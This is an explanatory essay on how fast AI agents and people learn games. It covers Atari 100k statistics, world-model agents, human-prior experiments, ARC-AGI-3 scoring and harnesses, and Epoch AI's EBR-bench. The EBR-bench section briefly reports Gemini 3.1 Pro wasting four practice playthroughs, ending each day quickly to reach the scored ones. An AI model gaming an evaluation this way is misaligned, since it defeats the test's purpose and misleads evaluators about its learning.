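Most Atari 100k papers before 2021 averaged scores over three or five training runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs. The median scores varied so much between sets that a reliable figure needed 50 to 100 runs. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. Even with 100 runs in each set, the medians of two sets from the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

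Differences in scoring rules caused further errors. Some papers reported the highest score an agent reached during training, while others reported its final score. The CURL paper used the highest score and claimed that its algorithm was better than an earlier one called DER. When Agarwal's team applied the same generous rule to DER, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result.

Few research groups can do 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend a confidence interval that can be calculated from just a few. The tester draws runs at random from those available for each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score. The tester does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The method works well with ten runs, but with three the interval is too narrow.

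### Practising in a learned model

An agent can learn more from each real step if it learns a model of the game, a network that predicts the next screen and reward from recent screens and an action. Kaiser's system, SimPLe, repeats three stages 15 times. It plays 6,400 steps of the real game, trains the model on recordings of that play, and improves its policy by playing inside the model. In total, it takes about 100,000 real steps and 15.2 million simulated steps. The simulated steps are equivalent to about 280 hours of play.

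Simulated play drifts from the real game because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each step right, it would complete 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. SimPLe therefore usually restarts the simulation from a recorded situation every 50 steps.

The advantage over systems without a model was smaller than it first seemed. SimPLe initially beat Rainbow, a strong rival, on almost all the games. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for short training, and each system did better on 13 of the 26 games. Kaiser's team also found that SimPLe's lead over another algorithm without a model had disappeared by 500,000 steps.

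*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that also uses its model to plan. Before each move, the model predicts what would follow each of several actions. Suppose moving left would earn 1 point and lead to a situation from which the agent expects 2 more, while moving right would earn nothing and lead to a situation from which it expects 4. With γ = 0.9, left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and right is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the agent prefers right. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose right in similar situations, and corrects the model wherever its prediction differed from the real game. The agent also replans from old recordings with its improved model, so it can learn from the same real step several times.

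The paper reports a mean normalised score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 on Atari 100k, and calls this "super-human performance". The scores it lists for each game give a mean of about 2.68 and a median of about 1.23. The agent beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. On Asterix it scored 61,810, compared with 8,503 for people. But on Private Eye it scored about 100, compared with 69,571, and on Freeway it did no better than random play. Breakout and Demon Attack account for 38% of the sum of the normalised scores. If each game's score is capped at 1, the human level, the mean is 0.66.

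The median is 18% higher than the original EfficientZero's. By Agarwal's estimates, a tester would need more than 25 runs to be confident of an improvement that small, and the table of Atari scores has no error bars. The table also includes BBF, an agent that does not plan with a model, which has a mean of 2.25 and a median of 0.92. Learning a model is therefore one way to reduce the experience an agent needs, but other methods can come close, at least on the mean.

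On nine of the games, the human score was higher than any agent's in the table. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* observes that these games mostly require a long search or careful exploration before the player scores any points, whereas the agents' easy wins come in fast games that award points often.

### Diamonds from recorded play

Minecraft is a harder test of exploration. To get a diamond, a player has to gather materials, make a series of tools and dig deep underground, in a world that is different every time. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports the first agents to do this without human data. All of them found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at Minecraft's 20 steps a second. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, but that doesn't include the time they spent learning how.

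A later agent, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three phases on recordings of people playing. It first learned to predict the next frames of video from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to predict which actions people took when pursuing a given task and which events earned a reward. In the last phase, it practised in games simulated by its own model, each starting from a recorded situation. Training made actions more likely if they led to more predicted reward than expected, and a penalty kept the agent's behaviour close to what people had done.

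According to Hafner and colleagues, Dreamer 4 is the first agent to obtain diamonds using only recordings, and it used 100 times less data than an earlier OpenAI system. Being first shows only that an agent sometimes succeeds, so its success rate also matters to anyone who wants to use it.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the recordings Dreamer 4 learned from at about 2,500 hours. Dreamer 4 therefore needed either no interaction with Minecraft or about 2,500 hours of it, depending on whether play by people counts. It learned much from the recordings that the 2023 agents had to discover, such as which tools to make, so it did not start from nothing as an Atari 100k agent does. But its method would suit a robot that could damage itself while learning by trial and error.

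### Should imagined games count?

If SimPLe's simulated steps count as experience, it used about 150 times as much as its Atari 100k result suggests. Byrnes, who proposed the driving experiment in the first section, argues that they should count when we compare machines with people. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing what he puts at 40 million games against itself. If somebody showed that it needed only 100 of those games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would find this interesting but would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

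Byrnes adds that a person who replays a chess game in their head takes in little else at the time, so the replay replaces other experience instead of adding to it. A computer, by contrast, can add millions of simulated games to its real ones. He accepts that this is useful when real data are scarce but thinks it has little bearing on whether machines learn as efficiently as people.

One argument for not counting imagined games is that people may practise in a similar way. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the brain probably uses some form of learned model, citing how it replays past activity. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) raises the possibility that some human learning happens offline, in dreams or quiet moments. If so, counting a machine's imagined games but not a person's would bias the comparison against the machine.

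At normal speed, SimPLe's 280 hours of simulated play would take a person nearly 12 days without sleep. People could match that only if their brains simulated events much faster than real life. One commenter under the post suggests that they do, mostly without our noticing. Byrnes finds this implausible, but neither offers a measurement.

A stronger reason to leave imagined games out of a count of data is that they supply no new information. A model trained on 100,000 real steps cannot add any fact about the game beyond what those steps and its prior contain, so practising in it uses only computing time. This is why limiting real steps makes sense for a robot or a laboratory, where each trial costs money. AlphaZero differs because its designers gave it the exact rules, which made its games against itself perfectly accurate. A tester who leaves those games out of the count should list the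 rules as part of AlphaZero's prior.

A fair report would therefore include the number of real and simulated steps, and any recordings or rules the agent received. SimPLe used about 100,000 real steps, 15.2 million simulated ones and no human recordings. Comparisons of how fast people and machines learn should use both numbers, because nobody knows how much people practise in their imagination.

### Taking familiar cues away from people

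People bring earlier knowledge to a new game. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much that knowledge helps. In the original game, the player had to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. Most of the other versions changed only how things looked and kept the same layout and shortest route. Each version had 120 players, who weren't told the goal.

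| Version | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects drawn misleadingly, such as an enemy drawn as a coin | 6.1 minutes |
| Textured space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes |
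| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual cues masked together | about 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone collected the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Hiding the blocks among decoys slowed people further, because they could no longer tell which places were worth visiting. In the hardest version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved almost at random. Many gave up, so if the 20-minute average covers only those who finished, it probably understates the difficulty.

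To check whether the new graphics had made the screen harder for any learner to interpret, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Masking the meaning of objects, hiding them among decoys and disguising the platforms made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers explain that its type of network treats similar patterns alike by design, so even an agent with random weights has some prior. They averaged only the runs in which the agent succeeded, which weakens the check.

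Visual knowledge explains only part of the difference between people and this agent. In a small game of the same kind, people needed about 3,000 actions and just under a minute, while the agent needed about 4 million actions. At that rate, the 20 minutes people spent on the hardest version comes to about 60,000 actions, still far fewer than the agent needed on an easier game. The remaining difference does not measure how much better people's way of learning is, because players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left, and the agent was an early design that newer ones would probably beat.

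Priors can also mislead. In another game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a machine human-like assumptions

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, instead tested a system that starts with built-in knowledge. The system, EMPA, receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it never has to learn to identify objects from pixels. It also assumes that objects of the same type behave alike, that contact between two types always has the same effects, such as pushing or destroying, and that a game ends when the number of objects of some type reaches zero.

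EMPA considers every set of rules that fits these assumptions and updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

p(rules | events) ∝ p(events | rules) × p(rules)

EMPA starts by treating all sets of rules as equally probable. If a red block touches the player and the player dies, sets in which red blocks are harmless become much less probable. With ten types of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, but about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could single out one of them. EMPA tests the rules by planning routes that bring together types of object it has not yet seen touch. Ten types form only 45 pairs, so it can learn most of the rules quickly.

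Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, each with several levels. All objects appeared as coloured blocks, so their appearance gave no clue to their function. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who completes all five levels in 500 steps scores 5/5 × 5/500 = 0.01, and one who completes four in 1,000 steps scores 4/5 × 4/1,000 = 0.0032. EMPA's efficiency was between 0.1 and 10 times that of people on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard deep-learning agent, had less than a hundredth of human efficiency on 67 games and less than a thousandth on 45.

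This agent is a weak representative of deep learning, because it explores at random for longer than most people need to finish a game. EMPA failed many games when it took random actions instead of planning its exploration. Its speed therefore depends on how it explores as well as on its assumptions about the rules.

Commenters under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disagree about what EMPA shows. One argues that if a known learning method can match people once it has good priors, much of people's speed must come from their priors too. Another replies that EMPA is no evidence about deep learning because it is not a deep-learning system. The first argument is sound, though limited. Together with Dubey's results, EMPA makes it much less likely that people learn games quickly only because the brain has a better learning algorithm. But EMPA's assumptions were unusually good,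 because it describes rules in a subset of the language the designers used to write the games. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work where the assumptions fit less well.

Neither experiment shows how a network could acquire such knowledge. Dubey's group notes that infants seem to develop a basic notion of objects before they learn to recognise particular kinds, which fits the large effect of hiding objects among decoys. This doesn't settle how much of the knowledge is inborn and how much babies learn by watching and handling things. Pretraining may give a model some of it, but only a test on unfamiliar games can show whether the model uses it to explore.

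## Scoring first encounters with unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 gives people and pretrained models games they have never seen and counts how many actions each needs to finish them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. Unlike the Atari agents, the models can use everything they learned in pretraining, so the designers tried to build games in which little of that knowledge would help.

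### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 135 turn-based games. The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

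Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to submit an action. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". Like the grid puzzles, they rely on basic knowledge, which here includes gravity and the idea that some objects pursue goals. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

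Official scores come from 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test models through their developers' online services. It keeps another 55 for its competition and has published the remaining 25 as a demonstration. The official leaderboard leaves out scores on the public games because they are easier and anyone can train a model on them.

### One player, forty actions

In an invented level of this kind, a yellow square is in a room with an orange patch on the floor. A grey wall separates this room from a second one, which contains a hollow square. An orange block sits in the only gap in the wall.

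The player presses each arrow key once (4 actions) and finds that the keys move the yellow square. They walk to the orange block (9) and push against it without effect (3). Then they wander round the room until they cross the patch (13), and the yellow square turns orange. They guess that the block lets through anything of its own colour, so they return to it (5), pass through and walk to the hollow square (6). The level ends, so reaching the hollow square was evidently the goal.

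The player took 40 actions in total. Someone who already knew the rules could have finished in 15, with 4 to the patch, 5 to the block and 6 to the hollow square. The player used the other 25 to find out what to do, and the score counts all 40.

A player can finish a level without understanding it. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3*, a second-hand account, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that clicking teleports the character. The theory was wrong, and the model failed the second level, which required matching shapes precisely.

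### From actions to a score

ARC Prize calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. Each input to the game counts as one action, while reasoning and the use of tools count for nothing. For a completed level,

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the human baseline for that level. An unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline for the invented level is 20, the player scores (20/40)² = 25%. Matching the baseline would earn 100%, and taking 100 actions would earn 4%.

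Without squaring, a player who took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 50%. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this would not distinguish nearly human play enough from much less efficient play.

The limit of 1.15 stops a player who finds an unusual shortcut from inflating the average. The formula printed in the paper squares the ratio after applying the limit, which would allow a level score of 132%. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets 1.15 as the maximum level score, and *VISTA* (2026), whose experiments used the official scorer, also applies the limit after squaring. With a baseline of 20 actions, a player who takes 19 scores 111%, and one who takes 18 or fewer scores 115%, so taking 10 actions scores no higher than taking 18.

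Later levels count for more. The game score is a weighted average in which each level's weight is its number:

(1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Here S₁ is the score for the first level and n is the number of levels. Suppose a player matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, takes twice the baseline on the fifth, and never finishes the sixth. The game score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25 + 0) / 21 = 54%. Matching the baseline on the last level would have added 29 points.

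A second limit caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed, which is 15/21 = 71% in this example. *Witness* (2026), a separate set of puzzle games that borrows the measure, explains that very efficient play on one level can make up for inefficient play on another, but never for an unsolved level. The final result is the average score over all games.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The paper describes the effect on scores as negligible because such a level could earn at most 4%. This is true for that level, but players have to complete the levels in order, so a model that is slow to understand level 2 may never reach the levels that count most, even if it would have played them well.

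### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they finished. Staff asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. No one played the same game twice, because ARC Prize wanted to measure how efficiently people learn a game rather than how well they remember it.

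ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed a level by number of actions and uses the middle person's count as the baseline, or the higher of the middle two counts. At launch, the baseline was the second-best count among ten players, according to The Decoder. If five people completed a level in 14, 16, 20, 25 and 31 actions, the old baseline would be 16 and the new one 20. Completing that level in 40 actions would score 16% under the old rule and 25% under the new one.

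ARC Prize made the change because the second-best player was sometimes lucky. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest action count out of reach. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer bring the score for an otherwise excellent game below 100%. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. ARC Prize lists new versions of 15 public games alongside these scoring changes, so public-set results from before and after are not strictly comparable.

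The benchmark's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person can finish them all. Across the public games, ARC Prize's figures show that 145 of 342 plays (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. People who give up before reaching a level don't affect its baseline, so the baselines for the hardest levels come from the more successful players.

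A forum user, momom2, calls the contrast between "100%" for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to produce a striking result. The objection to the comparison is fair, because the 100% reflects whether anyone could finish a game, while the 1% also depends on how efficiently the model played. But the average person still scored far above 1% on the public games, so the objection doesn't show that models were playing at a human level in March.

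OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. Unfinished games explain part of this low score, and the scoring rule explains more. If three people finish a level in 10, 20 and 40 actions and the baseline is 20, they score 115%, 100% and 25%. Their average is only 80% because the slow player loses 75 points relative to the baseline and the fast one gains 15.

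A model that scored 45% on the public set would therefore be playing about as well as the average tester. Official scores can't be compared directly with the testers' average, because the semi-private games are harder. People would probably average less than 48% on those games, but neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives a figure.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

The table shows the main official results on the semi-private games. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and may do.

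| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The other models at launch, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a copy of ARC Prize's announcement. The announcement also mentions a reworded prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry information from one turn to the next, so even the results labelled "Standard" do not all come from the same instructions.

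The 55 games are also a sample of the games that ARC Prize could have written. For an average of 62.7% over 55 games, the standard error can be as large as √(0.627 × 0.373 / 55), or 6.5 percentage points. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore be due to the choice of games. The rise since March is too large to be explained this way.

In September, many readers saw Astra's 99.9% compared with Sol's 7.8%, which is misleading because the two scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

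### What each harness lets the model remember

After each move, the Standard harness discards a reasoning model's private reasoning. The model keeps only what it writes in its visible reply, which ARC Prize describes as the notes it chooses to carry forward. If a model playing the invented level works out that the square and the block must match in colour but replies only "left", it has to work out the rule again on the next move.

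OpenAI identified a second problem in July. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 screens. Some later levels take people about 50 actions. A model could therefore lose the start of a level before reaching its end, unless it had written down what it learned there.

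The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a developer built for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning between moves. When the conversation grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary (compaction).

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction. Its score rose from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI reports a score only for the two settings together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Sol may have seen the public games in training, but that would have helped it in both conditions, so it probably doesn't explain the whole 25-point difference.

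ARC Prize's own tests of Astra give some idea of how the harness affects scores. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize lists scores for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons privately before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
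| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness a little private reasoning was worse than none. This is possibly because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it thinks in private and that reasoning is not kept. The top row also suggests that the Provider Adapter's advantage doesn't come only from retaining reasoning, since there should be little to retain at that setting. Its handling of long histories probably helps too.

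### Which harness is the fair test

ARC Prize argues that because the Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, differences in score reflect the models and not the engineering around them. ARC Prize also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

When a model plays with a harness specially built for certain games, a high score may reflect the designers' work more than the model's ability to learn. Researchers at Duke University developed such a harness around a few public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but that the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without it.

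This is weaker evidence against the Provider Adapter, which was not designed around these games. OpenAI argues that its models train with retained reasoning and compaction, and that customers use them that way. A test that removes both therefore measures a system that few people would use. The Standard harness also gives models a scratch pad, which the human testers didn't have, and discards their reasoning between moves, although the testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next.

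The Standard harness may not have treated all companies alike. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize connected to OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface offered. If it did, the interface may explain part of the difference between Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.16%.

One drawback of the Provider Adapter is that outsiders cannot read the private reasoning it carries forward, so they cannot check what the model has kept. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, but The Next Web points out that it uses documented features available to any customer. Rivals cannot attach OpenAI's memory features to their own models, though they can offer equivalents.

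The Standard score is better for comparing models, provided the interface is the same for all of them. The Provider Adapter score is more useful to someone deciding whether to use Astra, because its set-up is closer to the product. ARC Prize now plans to publish both.

Other teams report high scores after giving models files and programming tools. According to The Next Web, Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for the same model when it could search a log of the game and write its own scripts. These results are for the model and its tools together, but they suggest that Opus 5 could score far above its 30.16% with a better record of the game.

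### How Astra played

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

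A later system shows a similar pattern on the public games. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent called SARBLOH cleared 143 of 183 levels in one run. It scored only 59.4% overall, even though it used 77% as many actions as the baseline on the typical cleared level. In a second run, with a briefing and a map of the game, it used 68% as many actions as the baseline and scored 63.5%. It evidently lost points mainly by failing to clear levels, not by playing inefficiently on the ones it cleared.

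Astra recorded the rules in shorthand. In the game s5i5, which four of 11 people finished, coloured mechanisms grow, shrink and rotate when the player clicks certain cells. Astra referred to each mechanism by the number of its colour. Its note "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)" listed the cell to click for each operation, and "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" listed three planned changes in order. In another game, Astra recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything.

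Such notes are more informative than the score alone because they contain rules and plans that were not in the instructions and that the model could reuse on later levels. However, ARC Prize selected these examples, so they do not show how often Astra's notes were accurate.

ARC Prize also let Astra write and run programs in a different harness, PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Human testers had no such tools, so the results can't be compared fairly with theirs, but the setup is closer to how developers use these models.

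Comparing action counts with people's has a weakness even without tools. RHAE does not penalize thinking, so a model can examine thousands of possible moves before making one. The human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned their bonus for finishing, not for using few actions, so it often made sense for them to try something and see what happened. Astra used fewer actions than a typical successful tester, but people might also have used fewer if they had been paid to.

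The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### What ARC Prize does not claim

Around the benchmark's release, when the best scores were below 1%, Chollet said any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

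ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. They have a narrow format, each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A new employee, by contrast, may have to decide which of several goals matters, and may get a different result from the same action on another day.

As with the grid puzzles, the score does not measure how much related practice a model had before the test. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that leading models had trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or by accident, and developers could do the same with games. The private games use different mechanics from the public ones, so such training is less effective but still possible. When Claude Opus 5 made its large gain in July, The Decoder considered targeted training a plausible cause and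 noted that Anthropic had not explained the result.

When ARC Prize published Astra's results, it had not named a successor but said it was considering how to test whether systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations. *Witness* reports scores without the 1.15 limit and compares action counts with the shortest possible solution, so it can still distinguish between players who are all better than the human reference. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the first run of each game, so its scores don't measure how much a system would gain from playing the same game again.

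## Testing whether practice improves performance

To test whether practice helps, researchers have a system play the same game, or do the same kind of task, many times and measure whether it does better on later attempts than on earlier ones. A high score on the first attempt isn't evidence of improvement, because the system hadn't practised yet.

### Slope, starting level and a control

The simplest measure of improvement is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores:

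slope = Σ(t − t̄)(s_t − s̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here s_t is the score on attempt t, and t̄ and s̄ are the averages of the attempt numbers and the scores. Suppose system A scores 15, 16, 15, 16 and 15 points on five attempts at a game, and system B scores 4, 6, 7, 9 and 11. A scores higher on every attempt, but its slope is zero because its scores have no upward trend. Only B improves, with a slope of 1.7 points per attempt.

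Random variation in scores makes the slope hard to measure. If scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points, the slope over ten attempts has a standard error of 2/√82.5 = 0.22 points per attempt. The total improvement from the first attempt to the tenth then has a standard error of about 2 points and a 95% margin of error of about 3.9 points, so a single run can miss an improvement of 3 points. Averaging ten separate runs reduces the margin to about 1.2 points.

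A rising slope can also have causes other than learning. The later tasks may be easier. An agent that knows that only its last attempts count may experiment at first and try to score well at the end, so its score will rise even if the experiments taught it nothing. Testers can control for this by giving the same task to a fresh copy of the system, which has no notes or memory of earlier attempts and tries to score well from the start. The gain from practice is the practised system's score minus the fresh copy's. If B scores 11 on its fifth attempt and a fresh copy scores 10 on the same task, practice has contributed 1 point, despite the steep slope.

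### An obscure board game, played up to thirty times

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built EBR-bench around the board game Earthborne Rangers, in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch chose it because few people write about it, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies. The game also consists almost entirely of cards, so weak vision or spatial reasoning shouldn't hold a model back. The benchmark uses the first five days of the game's campaign, which take a person two to four hours to play through once.

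In Epoch AI's launch report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), each agent played the game 10 or 30 times and could consult the rulebook, a card database and a map. The researchers encouraged the agents to take notes and told them that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count, so they could use the first 8 or 24 to experiment. The score was the number of objectives completed, out of 21.

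Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no visible improvement over 30 playthroughs, and all stayed far below an expert human player's score of 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which were about a year older, because they started from a higher level, not because they improved faster with practice.

### Fatigue as a measure of skill

Much of the gap between the models and the expert came from how they handled fatigue. A player starts with a deck of 24 cards. Creatures and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. A careful player deals with these threats using few resources before pursuing an objective. The models often went straight for the objective and lost cards to fatigue.

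| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The right-hand column fits the formula 24 / (1 + fatigue), as it would if each round also used up one card through normal play. Over five days, the expert gets about 75 rounds, the models 38 and a random player 27. The models are about halfway between random play and the expert in fatigue but only a quarter of the way in rounds, because avoiding a point of fatigue adds more rounds when fatigue is already low. A model that slowly learned to avoid fatigue would therefore gain most of its extra rounds late in the learning process.

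Fatigue can be measured in every round, so it could reveal learning before the number of objectives changes. Neither measure showed any sign of learning in the July tests. Low fatigue can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fatigue became very low in playthroughs 21 to 24, but only because the model wasted these four chances to practise by ending each day as fast as possible to reach the playthroughs that counted.

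The agents also explored little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 types of deck, counting only the main choices. Each model used a single type for between half and all of its exploratory playthroughs. 24 playthroughs are too few to try every type, but a player who tries only one or two has little to compare. Opus 4.8 tried about a quarter as many decks as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1.

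To test whether poor notes were the problem, the researchers wrote the notes themselves. With a strategy guide containing everything an experienced player could think of, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives but still fell well short of the expert. This suggested that they had trouble using good advice as well as producing it. A later guide, which recommended a particular deck and gave explicit steps, helped more, so the models' difficulty in July was partly in turning general advice into moves.

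The July result has other limits. The human comparison rested on one experienced player's recollections. Most models had only one to three runs, and Epoch's researchers thought GPT-5.2 might be about as good as GPT-5.5. They used a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In a few informal trials, more elaborate software and the ability to run code did not significantly improve performance.

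### From flat scores to some learning

Epoch AI has since revised the test several times. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's current page, describes a control that Epoch AI introduced at the end of July. One copy of a model plays ten times and another plays twice, and both are told that their last two playthroughs count. The learning score is the better of the first copy's last two results minus the better of the second copy's two. Both copies may take notes, so the control has some memory, and the score measures the benefit of eight extra playthroughs.

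Early learning scores were either indistinguishable from zero or negative, meaning that the model did worse after more practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. The July report's title therefore no longer describes the newest models.

How much the models learn is less certain. Epoch AI has reduced its larger experiments from ten runs to five. If a model's result varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 objectives, the difference between the averages of two sets of five runs has a standard error of about 1.3, so chance could explain a gain of 2 objectives but is very unlikely to explain a gain of 5. Memory settings affect scores about as much as practice does. When the harness summarised the record of play earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points (2.8 objectives) higher and Claude Fable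 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

Generality Labs, an auditor that Epoch AI hired, had raised this problem in July. It praised the game as a test but found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of a strategy and left contradictions in them. It proposed making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure. This is reasonable for judging a product as sold, but a low learning score doesn't show that the same model would also fail with better software around it.

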